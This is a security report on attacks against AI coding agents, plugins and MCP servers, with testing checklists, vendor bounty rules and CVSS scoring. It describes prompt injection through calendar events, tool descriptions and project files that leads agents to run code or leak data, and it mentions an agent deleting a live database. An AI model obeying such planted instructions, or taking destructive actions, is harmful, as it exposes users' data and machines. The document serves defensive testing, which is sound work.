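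This is less surprising for Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro. All three are built on VS Code, so a feature that is dangerous in one is likely to be dangerous in the others. The identifiers show that somebody accepted 24 of the flaws as vulnerabilities, but they don't show how many the vendors had fixed when Marzouk published.

Rehberger's series, the Month of AI Bugs, appeared in August 2025. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of them about a named product:

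| Product | Posts |
| --- | --- |
| Windsurf | 4 |
| Amp, Devin, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer | 3 each |
| OpenHands | 2 |
| ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex, Anthropic's file-system MCP server, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Manus, Kiro, Cline | 1 each |

The other two posts cover research agents in general and AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spreads through coding agents. The number of posts is only a rough measure of the number of flaws, since one post is mostly about the experience of testing Devin and others describe more than one way to steal data. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the later conference paper, reports "over two dozen" previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some of the products, such as Devin and Jules, run on the vendor's servers, so an attack on them would not directly compromise a developer's laptop.

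Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) says that Rehberger's cases came from a year of testing agents and working with vendors, and that the aim was to raise awareness. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) adds that vendors had fixed many of the flaws, and that the series would also name cases where vendors had not responded, to put pressure on them. Rehberger did not choose the cases as a representative sample, so four posts about Windsurf and one about Cursor are poor evidence that Windsurf was four times as dangerous.

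The collections are better evidence that vendors kept making the same mistakes. Halfway through August, Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann* that every tool covered so far was vulnerable to classic prompt injection. *Bad Vibes*, a conference talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026), was subtitled "Pwning Coding Agents 70 Times With The Same Bugs".

### Who bears the risk of an untrusted project

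Vendors don't accept all of these findings as vulnerabilities. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from May 2026, showed that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and the command-line tools for Cursor and Copilot all start a project's MCP servers as soon as the developer trusts the folder. These servers are ordinary programs with the developer's full access to the computer. Anthropic declined the report. In its view, the trust prompt is the security boundary, and a developer who accepts it has consented to everything in the project's configuration.

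There is a good argument for this. Developers have always had to decide whose code to run, and building or testing a malicious project could harm them without any AI. If a developer was going to run the project anyway, an attacker gains little from the assistant's settings. A tool that never ran anything specified in a project's configuration would also be much less useful to teams that deliberately share configuration.

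Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, and objects that developers don't know what they are agreeing to. Earlier versions of Claude Code warned that a project's MCP settings could execute code and offered to open the project without them. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about whether the developer trusts the project. The other tools varied:

| Tool | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists each server | Default answer |
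| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code gives a much stronger warning about another setting, which turns off approval for its built-in tools. If a project tries to use it, a red warning appears and the default answer is to leave. Anthropic told Adversa AI that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is an additional layer of defense. That may explain the difference, but a developer still gets the weaker warning for programs that can start without any decision by the model.

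Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, raised the same dispute about individual approvals. In six assistants, a malicious project could make the agent change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer while the developer saw only the name of a harmless project file. AWS, Cursor and Google fixed the problem in Amazon Q Developer, Cursor and Antigravity. The makers of Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but gave no further updates. Anthropic rejected the report because the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

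Anthropic later told Wiz that Claude Code had gained a warning about such files in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so a tester should check the installed version rather than rely on either. A user who approves a prompt that names the wrong file hasn't given informed consent, and three large vendors treated this as a flaw to fix.

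Anthropic's position also works badly when nobody is there to answer the trust prompt. Companies run coding agents on build servers, which automatically test proposed changes to a project. Adversa AI found that Claude Code skips the prompt on these servers, so a stranger's proposed change could run code with access to the server's secrets without anyone approving it.

Developers are also hard to protect when they open a project to find out whether it is safe, because they can't follow the advice to open only projects they trust. Adversa AI's digest describes an attack in which files in a repository led an agent reviewing the code to execute it.

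The Stack quotes GitHub's Michael Stepankin as saying that people still need to monitor carefully what the model does. This advice is sensible when a prompt shows the real action before it happens. But in Windsurf, according to Wiz, the agent wrote the file before the accept and reject buttons appeared.

The researchers have the better argument about what a prompt should say, but the vendors are right that no prompt can make a hostile project safe to run. Opening unfamiliar projects on a machine that has nothing worth stealing works as a precaution under either view, so an employer doesn't have to settle the dispute. The security companies on the researchers' side sell products for this problem, but Datadog Security Labs' main recommendation, a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, doesn't require buying those products.

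### What a tester or employer should check

An employer should first list the machines where coding agents run, including laptops and build servers, and note whose code the agents read there and which credentials they could reach. Without this list, nobody can tell which keys to replace after a developer opens a malicious project. Recording which agents have access to production systems also helps. Adversa AI's digest includes a user's report of losing a live database ten minutes into a first session with Claude Code, with no attacker involved.

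The tester should next check the version of each tool, including those that update automatically, since a company's network settings can block updates. Cursor should be at least version 3.0 to include Wiz's fix, and the language server behind Amazon Q Developer should be at least 1.69.0. For Claude Code, an old minimum such as 1.0.93 is not enough, because the Git problem returned after Anthropic fixed it. The tester should look up the latest advisories and repeat the relevant test after each major update.

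Testers should work on a disposable computer or virtual machine, with fake keys where developers keep real ones. They can then ask the assistant, as an ordinary user would and without any injection, to make a harmless change to each file that controls an assistant, the editor or another development tool. If the assistant can save the change without asking for approval, an injected instruction may be able to do the same. If it does ask, testers should check that the file named in the request is the one that changes, and that nothing changes before the developer agrees.

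To test what a coding assistant runs when it opens a project, the tester needs a project whose hooks, tasks and MCP servers only write a line to a log. Adversa AI has published a harmless example that opens the calculator. The tester opens the project, waits before answering the trust prompt, and checks the log, then checks it again after refusing trust and once more after accepting. Anything that runs before the answer or after a refusal is a flaw under Anthropic's rules. Whatever runs after acceptance shows how much one click authorizes.

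Projects that arrive as a zip file or a shared folder are worth testing separately. Heaton advises against pointing an agent at them because they can include the sender's Git settings. Downloading a project with Git usually avoids this, since Git creates new settings on the developer's machine, but the download still includes any hooks and MCP settings in the project.

For each local service, the tester should check whether a page from an unrelated website can connect to it and whether the agent can use it to get around the sandbox. The network test should cover more than web traffic, because a company that monitors only web requests could miss data leaving through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. Two posts in Rehberger's series, on Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer, describe data leaving this way.

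NVIDIA's security testers regard three controls as mandatory for coding agents: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the project, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. The third matters because many dangerous files are inside the project. The operating system or a central policy should enforce these blocks so that the agent can't change them. Claude Code, for example, lets an administrator install settings that no project can override, including a list of permitted MCP servers. A permitted server or add-on may still be untrustworthy. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in four coding agents that let a plugin's owner replace an approved version with malicious code.

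The simplest protection on build servers is to run agents only on changes that a person has reviewed. If the company needs an agent to examine strangers' changes, the server it runs on should hold no production passwords or publishing keys. Adversa AI also recommends blocking any proposed change that adds or edits MCP settings until a person has reviewed it.

An employer that discovers an agent has already run on untrusted projects should not rely on the agent's logs to show whether anything happened, because a project's code can run before the first prompt. Records of which programs the agent started, from which folder and when, are more useful. If no such records exist, it is safer to replace every credential the computer could reach.

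## Testing plugins, connectors and MCP servers

A plugin, connector or MCP server adds someone else's code to an LLM application. It usually also holds a token that gives access to one of the user's accounts, and it supplies text that the model reads to learn what it can do. A tester has to check the code, the token and the text separately, because a sensible description doesn't show that the code is safe, and safe code can still hold a token that gives far too much access.

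### ChatGPT's first plugins and what replaced them

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Each one ran on its developer's servers, and the developer wrote two descriptions of it, one for users and one for the model. ChatGPT added the second description to the prompt, and the model used it to decide when to call the plugin and what data to send.

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023. They listed possible attacks, checked each plugin's descriptions and technical specification against the list, and tried out the suspicious plugins in ChatGPT. They found 35 plugins that could collect users' data in risky ways and 27 that could help someone take over a user's account on another service. They did not show that any developer had attacked users, and the cause may often have been carelessness.

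One plugin for managing servers asked users to type their password or private key into the chat. Another, which turned conversations into PDF files, received credentials that the researchers had included in a test conversation, although its privacy policy said it collected no personal information. The store listed a plugin called Upskillr under two developers, with identical code. The researchers could not tell whether the apparent copy was malicious.

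OpenAI replied that the findings posed no security risk to its platform. That may be narrowly true, since a plugin that collects server passwords does not break into ChatGPT, but a user who enters a password could lose control of the server. Iqbal and colleagues told OpenAI that users and other plugins were at risk too.

On March 13, 2024, Salt Security (2024) published a different set of flaws in the login steps through which a plugin gets its token. For these steps, most services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without revealing the password. The user approves the connection, the service issues a short code, and the application exchanges the code for a token.

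One flaw in ChatGPT itself let an attacker install a malicious plugin on a victim's account by sending the victim an approval code. Anything the victim typed afterward might go to the attacker. Another flaw was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, which did not check that the person requesting a code was the user the code represented. An attacker who supplied a victim's user ID could get into the victim's GitHub account through a plugin called AskTheCode. SC Media describes this as a zero-click attack.

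Several other plugins did not check where the login code would be sent, so a crafted link could send it to an attacker. SecurityWeek names one of them, Charts by Kesem AI. All of these are familiar OAuth mistakes that don't involve misleading a model. Salt Security said that the companies fixed the flaws quickly and that it had seen no evidence of exploitation.

By then, OpenAI had nearly phased out the original plugins. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, users could not start new conversations with them after March 19, 2024, and existing ones ended on April 9. OpenAI had already introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services through "actions". Salt Security warned that these carried similar risks.

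OpenAI later launched apps in ChatGPT, which are built on MCP. The name "plugin" came back on July 9, 2026, when a Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory, according to release notes reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says a current plugin can bundle connected apps and skills, which are written instructions for the model. Advice from 2023 about "ChatGPT plugins" therefore concerns a different product, though its warnings about passwords and descriptions still apply.

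Since May 2026, ChatGPT has read the general instructions an MCP server sends when it connects, as well as the descriptions of individual tools, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. A tester therefore has more text to read than in 2023.

### Command injection in MCP clients and servers

An application connects to an MCP server through its client, which requests a list of the server's tools. The list includes each tool's name, description and required inputs. A local server runs on the user's computer with the user's access to files, while a remote server runs as a web service.

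Of the 24 MCP vulnerabilities in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in the kits developers use to build both, so testing only servers would have missed more than half. Eighteen of the 24 came from accepting input without checking it properly.

CVE-2025-6514 was a flaw of this kind on the client side. When many applications could connect only to local servers, users installed a go-between called mcp-remote to reach remote ones. If a remote server required a login, mcp-remote requested the address of the server's login page and opened it in the user's browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that on Windows, mcp-remote did this through PowerShell, which runs commands and could treat part of a malicious address as one.

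The attack worked as soon as mcp-remote connected, without the model calling a tool. This could happen when the user saved the configuration or restarted the application. On Windows the attacker could run any command, while on macOS and Linux JFrog could only start programs, with limited control over what they did. Even if the server was trustworthy, someone on the same local network could replace its response when the connection was unencrypted. The flaw had a severity score of 9.6 and was fixed in version 0.1.16.

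Anthropic's own MCP server for Git had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-68144. It passed inputs from the client into Git commands without checking them. An attacker who planted text where the model would read it might get the model to supply a malicious input, which the server would run with the developer's access. Anthropic fixed this in version 2025.12.17. A tester with the source code can look for every command that contains outside text, including a remote server's replies.

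### A developer tool without a login

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, consists of a web page for the developer and a background program that runs a command to start the server under test. Before version 0.14.1, the background program carried out requests to run commands without checking who had sent them. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) shows that a malicious website could send such a request through the developer's browser and run code on the developer's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a CVSS severity score of 9.4.

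Some developers may not have known that the Inspector was running, because a command in Anthropic's quick-start guide started it automatically. Lumelsky also found copies that anyone on the internet could reach. After the fix, the Inspector required a secret session token and rejected requests from unfamiliar websites. OpenClaw's local service required a token from the start but leaked it, so a tester should check for both protections.

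Lumelsky's employer, Oligo Security, reported the flaw on April 18, 2025, and learned that another researcher had reported it on March 26. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) dates the public advisory to June 13. Updating the main copy of the Inspector on a computer may not be enough, since individual projects can contain their own older copies.

### Descriptions that mislead the model

In tool poisoning, a tool's description includes instructions for the model, such as to read a file of passwords before using the tool and not tell the user. The attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, because the description is in the prompt as soon as the application loads the tool and can influence how the model uses other tools.

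In the 2023 plugin store, Iqbal and colleagues found a plugin whose description could take over a ChatGPT session. They also pointed out that a developer could change a description after OpenAI had accepted the plugin, although OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed.

To check for this, the tester needs the full text that the model receives, which may be longer than what the application shows users. The developer should be able to explain anything in it about other tools, unrelated files or what to tell the user. A suspicious passage may be harmless. For example, a shop might reasonably tell the model to "use this tool before the payment tool".

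Tool descriptions can also help defenders. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and proposes adding security guidance to the descriptions. This might make a model less likely to pass on a dangerous input, but it can't replace a check in the server's code, because an attacker who sends requests directly to the server can ignore the description.

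### More access than the task needs

Anthropic's Git server is another example of overly broad access. Users could restrict it to one repository, but before version 2025.12.17 it did not properly check whether a requested path was inside that repository. An attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2025-68145, to reach other repositories. The server typically had access to all the developer's files, so no other control prevented this. Running it under a separate account that could open only the one repository would have limited the damage.

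Another version of the problem occurs in servers that take the token a user sent them and use it to contact another service. That service receives only the user's valid token, so its records attribute the server's actions to the user. If the server is remote, the token is also on a machine that the user doesn't control.

### How common the flaws are

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the entire official MCP registry in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan could download source code for 14,353 of them. A program then searched the code for patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness.

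Such programs raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked a sample of 42 findings of each of the seven kinds reported. Only 7 of the 42 command injection findings were real. The program had flagged 152 servers for command injection, so probably about 25 of them (152 × 7/42) have the vulnerability.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Share of scanned servers | Share after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
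| Open to the network without a login | 1,373 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Outside code with no fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Fetches any address it receives | 191 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Forwards the caller's credential | 98 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Overly broad access | 127 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Instructions hidden in tool descriptions | 0 | 0% | Not applicable |

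About 7.6% of servers had a high-severity weakness after correction. One person did all the checking, and Kraishan did not run any of the servers, so the findings only indicate risk. The low figure for overly broad access is the least reassuring in the table, because a pattern search can find code that asks for every permission but can't determine which permissions the task needs.

Command injection is rare among servers in the registry but was the most common type among the 24 published vulnerabilities. The two counts differ because researchers look for serious flaws in widely used software and request CVE identifiers for them, while most servers in the registry are obscure (the median server has one star on GitHub).

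Popularity was a poor guide to safety. High-severity findings affected 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second least popular tenth, with no steady trend between them. An outdated connection method called SSE was a better warning sign, as 44.2% of the 308 servers that listed it had a high-severity finding.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers instead of source code. In July 2026 Padilla found 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers. The vulnerabilities included database injection and a flaw that apparently let an attacker use a server to contact the internal address where Amazon's cloud provides credentials.

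Of the 414 servers in the study, 91.8% did not use OAuth, but not all of these were open, since some required an API key or a fixed token. In one of Padilla's four scans, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) offered tools without requiring any credential, which is a better estimate of how many were completely open. Even some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess.

The two studies define tool poisoning differently. Padilla's program flagged 47 of the 414 servers, using a wider category that includes servers whose list of tools changes during a session without notice, which can happen innocently. Kraishan found no poisoning, but looked only for fairly obvious wording and would have missed disguised instructions. Obvious poisoning is therefore very rare in the official registry, but there is no good estimate of how many servers are malicious.

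Padilla sent test attacks to strangers' servers, but only those needed to show that a flaw existed. A company's tester should get the operator's permission first or, if the server is open source, install a private copy to test.

### Components that turn hostile

The flaws described so far were mistakes, and installing an update fixed them. A malicious component does what its author intends, so an update can deliver the attack. The three packages that planted hooks in Claude Code projects were malicious from the start. A component can also become malicious later, if its developer sells it or an attacker gets into the developer's account.

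MCP users would have trouble noticing such a change. Among the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Much of this was harmless, since the figure includes any server whose description was rewritten. More worryingly, 370 servers kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a user's software isn't notified and can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

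The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether a tool's description or inputs have changed. Kraishan found that half the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, and concludes that a user's review is typically out of date within a day. That conclusion is too strong, because many users install a server long after its first day, when it may be changing less. Still, approving a server once is not enough.

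For a local server, a company can pin the version, which means recording a digital fingerprint of the approved package and refusing anything that doesn't match. This blocks a malicious update but also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions promptly. Pinning gives much less protection with a remote server, because its operator can replace the code at any time. The company can only pin the address and regularly compare the list of tools with a saved copy.

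### The Salesloft Drift theft

Attackers can also steal the tokens a component holds without changing its code. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot for corporate websites. Many customers had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, which stores their sales and customer records.

In August 2025, attackers obtained those tokens and used them to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reports Google's finding that the theft began as early as August 8 and lasted until at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though some of them may not have lost data.

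Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift on August 20. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but did not say that anyone had stolen them. Customers who followed the instructions blocked further use of the stolen tokens without learning that they had reason to check for data theft. Google issued a public warning six days later.

On August 9, the attackers had also used stolen tokens to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to a feature called Drift Email, according to Wiz. Google canceled the tokens and disabled the connection, and Drift was removed from Salesforce's app store. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported that by August 29 Google was advising customers to treat the tokens for Drift's connections to services other than Salesforce as compromised too.

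Wiz's advice went further and covered the API keys and other credentials of every application connected to Drift. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes the attackers searching the data they had exported. Sales and support records can contain passwords that customers sent to staff, so a theft from one system can lead to thefts from others.

The theft depended very little on AI. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst as saying that the attackers used a Python tool to automate the exports. They had valid tokens, so they did not need to trick Drift's model, and Google said they did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. The same could have happened with a calendar or survey tool that held equally powerful tokens.

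AI probably had more to do with why the tokens existed. A chatbot is more useful to a sales team if it can read and update customer records, so companies have a reason to give it access. Defenses against prompt injection would not have helped these victims, but tokens that could read fewer records or that worked only from Drift's own servers might have.

### A checklist for approving a connector

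Suppose the appliance company wants its support-desk assistant to look up deliveries through a courier's MCP server. A review is useful only if employees can't add connectors without one, so the company should first check who can add them. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces block members from uploading plugins or creating ones that use MCP servers unless an administrator allows it, but Business workspaces enable apps by default.

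1. Confirm the publisher. Follow a link from the courier's own website, because a directory can contain a copy under the same name. OpenAI's "Verified" badge means that OpenAI has reviewed a plugin for quality, reliability and usefulness, and OpenAI says it does not replace a security review.
2. Find out where the code runs. Put a local server in a container or under an account that can open only the files it needs. For a remote server, ask what data the operator stores and for how long.
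3. Read the permissions on the token. The assistant needs to look up deliveries, so a token that can also cancel them is too powerful. Reject any connector that asks for a password or private key in the chat.
4. Try the server without a credential, with the operator's permission. If it lists its tools or runs one, the courier has a flaw to fix before the connection goes ahead.
5. Save and read everything the model will receive, including tool descriptions, server instructions and skills.
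6. Run a few ordinary requests with made-up customer details and inspect what the connector sends. A delivery lookup should need an order number and perhaps a postcode. If the whole conversation goes out, find out why.
7. Pin the version of a local server or the address of a remote one. Review the connector again if the address, the permissions or the list of tools changes.
8. Require a person's approval for changes. Since June 2026, ChatGPT administrators have been able to make connected apps ask every time, before any change, or only before important changes. "Before any change" is a sensible setting for a new connector.
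9. Practice shutting it off. List every token the connector holds, cancel one and check that it stops working. Make sure the logs show which records a token has read, because customers needed that information after the Drift theft. ChatGPT controls plugins and apps separately, so disabling a plugin may leave its app connected.

If the company approves the connector, the tester also has to update the map of the assistant. The courier's delivery notes are a fourth untrusted input, since a stranger may have written them. The lookup requests are a fifth channel by which data can leave. The number of data-theft paths therefore rises from 12 to 20 (4 inputs × 5 channels).

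## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability and scoring it

Vendors seldom accept a report just because the researcher got an assistant to follow a stranger's instructions. Most also want the attack to cross a security boundary, meaning that the attacker reads, changes or runs something without permission, and they expect the researcher to demonstrate the harm.

If a hostile ticket makes the appliance company's support-desk assistant reply in rhyme, that is prompt injection, but nobody has lost anything. If the ticket makes the assistant reveal another customer's address, the attacker has crossed a security boundary. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties (programs that pay researchers for reporting flaws), treats a very similar example as an ordinary breach of confidentiality. Under 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty for AI products, an injection counts as a vulnerability in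 the application if it lets someone read, write or execute what they shouldn't.

The assistant might instead reveal its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Microsoft does not consider this a vulnerability, which is reasonable as long as the instructions contain no secrets. A developer who put a password in them has made a separate mistake.

Jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its content rules, mostly don't count as vulnerabilities either. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons for leaving them out of a bounty. They usually affect only the user's own session, and duplicates are hard to identify, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid. OpenAI argued in an older version of its security bounty that such problems are not discrete bugs that can be fixed directly.

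### The rules at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft has a severity table for AI flaws. Anthropic last revised its public bounty policy in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for AI safety and abuse in March, alongside its older security bounty. Google's bounty for AI products dates from October 2025, when Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced it in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* give more detail on its scope.

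| Vendor | Prompt injection | Data leaks | Jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Critical if it steals another user's data or acts for them without a click, Important if it needs one or more clicks | Extracting other users' confidential input is Important; extracting the system prompt doesn't count | Handled as content issues, with no severity rating |
| Google | Counts if it causes harm, such as unlocking a door | Count if sensitive data leaves without the user's approval | Out of scope; users report them inside the product |
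| OpenAI | Counts if it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time and does harm | Count for users' sensitive data and OpenAI's proprietary information | Out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned by name | No specific rule; every report needs a working demonstration | Out of scope here, but a separate program pays for some |

The two accounts of Google's rules seem to conflict. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection as out of scope, while OODA Loop's examples of qualifying bugs include an injection that emails a summary of someone's mailbox to the attacker. The likely explanation is that Google won't pay for an injection that only changes what the model writes, but will pay for one that results in theft or an unlocked door.

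Anthropic's policy is the hardest to apply to prompt injection. It excludes "model content and responses", but Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompts and warns that many will duplicate problems it is already fixing. Under the policy, a user who lets Claude Code edit files without asking accepts the risk that another program will execute one of those files, so Anthropic does not consider that a vulnerability. Microsoft fixed a similar problem in GitHub Copilot, but Copilot's users had not chosen a special mode.

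Anthropic can pay more for a jailbreak than other companies pay for many security flaws. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of questions, if it extracts detailed and dangerous biological information. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

A bounty's scope is narrower than a vendor's definition of a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. Reports outside a program's scope can still lead to a fix, and some qualify for an award under Microsoft's general policy.

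Vendors may also refuse to pay for a flaw because they already know about it. After researchers reported problems in Google's coding editor Antigravity, Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues", and Willison notes that this made them ineligible for rewards. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five flaws in the editor. About six months earlier, Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf, whose code Google licensed, and he found that Google had not addressed them in Antigravity.

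The size of a reward is a poor guide to severity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub $500 for injection attacks that could steal keys and access tokens. The reward may also depend on how a researcher describes the flaw. For a Critical flaw, Microsoft's Copilot program pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. Microsoft pays the highest award that applies, so a researcher should demonstrate any data theft or code execution as well as the manipulation of the model.

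### The calendar invitation that Anthropic declined to fix

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported that one Google Calendar event could let an attacker run code on a computer with Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop assistant to other programs. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who lets Claude manage a crowded schedule. Claude reads an event containing an attacker's instructions and follows them, using an extension with full access to the computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that 50 extensions were affected. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0.

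Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model" (quoted in Filae's essay *On the Threat Model*, 2026). It described the MCP integration in Claude Desktop as "a local development tool that operates within the user's own environment." According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts. The argument was about whether the vendor should ship a locked-down product or customers should configure it safely.

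Anthropic's position has some merit. The user installed both the calendar connection and the powerful extension, and each worked as intended. The danger came from combining them, so there may be no single faulty line of code to fix. Claude would also be much less useful for scheduling if it could never act on what it read in a calendar.

LayerX has the better case for calling this a vulnerability. The user let Claude act on the calendar but never agreed to let anyone who can send an invitation run commands. Running the tool locally doesn't make the invitation more trustworthy. The attack crosses a boundary and does obvious harm, so it would probably count under Microsoft's rules, which rate an injection that performs privileged actions for another user without a click as Critical.

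The 10.0 score is easier to question, because it requires low attack complexity and LayerX writes that the attack works "under specific conditions". Changing only the attack complexity to high would lower the score to 9.0, which is still critical.

Vendors decline other reports for better reasons. Microsoft rejected all four problems that the engineer John Russell reported in Copilot. One, according to TecnetOne, was prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, which Microsoft's rules exclude. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* is a harder case. The vendor replied that VS Code's Workspace Trust feature, which asks whether to trust a project, should prevent the attack. Adversa AI and Wiz had the same dispute about consent with Anthropic.

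A researcher can prepare for such a reply by naming the boundary in the report. "A person outside the company can read an employee's mail" is harder to dismiss than "the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection". Listing everything the victim must have installed, approved or clicked also helps, because the vendor will ask and the score depends on it.

### Working out EchoLeak's 9.3

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines eight judgments about a flaw. Scorers write these as a line of abbreviations called a vector. For EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email, the vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N. The CVSS standard gives each value a fixed weight:

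| Metric | EchoLeak's value | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Determines which formula applies |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

The first four weights give exploitability, a measure of how easy the attack is:

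8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The last three describe the damage. CVSS first combines them into one number:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

Scope is "changed" when a flaw in one component does damage beyond that component's own security authority. In that case, the impact is:

7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.72

The score is 1.08 times the sum of exploitability and impact. For EchoLeak, that is just under 9.3, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, giving 9.3.

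The arithmetic is exact, but some of the values are debatable. The victim had to ask Copilot a question, which a strict scorer might count as user interaction, lowering the score to 8.2. "None" is still the better choice for user interaction, because the victim only had to use Copilot normally. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that the attack was the AI-agent equivalent of a zero-click attack on a phone. The newer CVSS 4.0 has a middle value, "passive", for victims who only use a product normally.

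Scope and integrity make a bigger difference. With scope unchanged and no effect on integrity, EchoLeak would score 7.5.

### One click and SearchLeak's two scores

SearchLeak, the attack that began with a link to Copilot's search page, has two official scores. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives it 6.5, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives it 7.5. The two vectors differ only in user interaction, which Microsoft lists as required and the NVD lists as none.

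Required interaction has a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.85 when no interaction is required, which reduces exploitability from 3.89 to 2.84. Scope is unchanged in both vectors, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. Adding the unrounded exploitability and impact gives 6.43 and 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5 and 7.5. The higher score moves the flaw from medium to high severity, so a company that sets repair deadlines by severity would treat it as more urgent.

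Microsoft's value is the right one, because the victim had to click a link. CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates the NVD's vector to June 8. Varonis published its account a week later, and Microsoft's one-sentence description didn't mention a link, so the NVD's analyst may not have known about the click. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) flagged the NVD's value as unusual for this kind of flaw and advised readers to check it against Microsoft's advisory.

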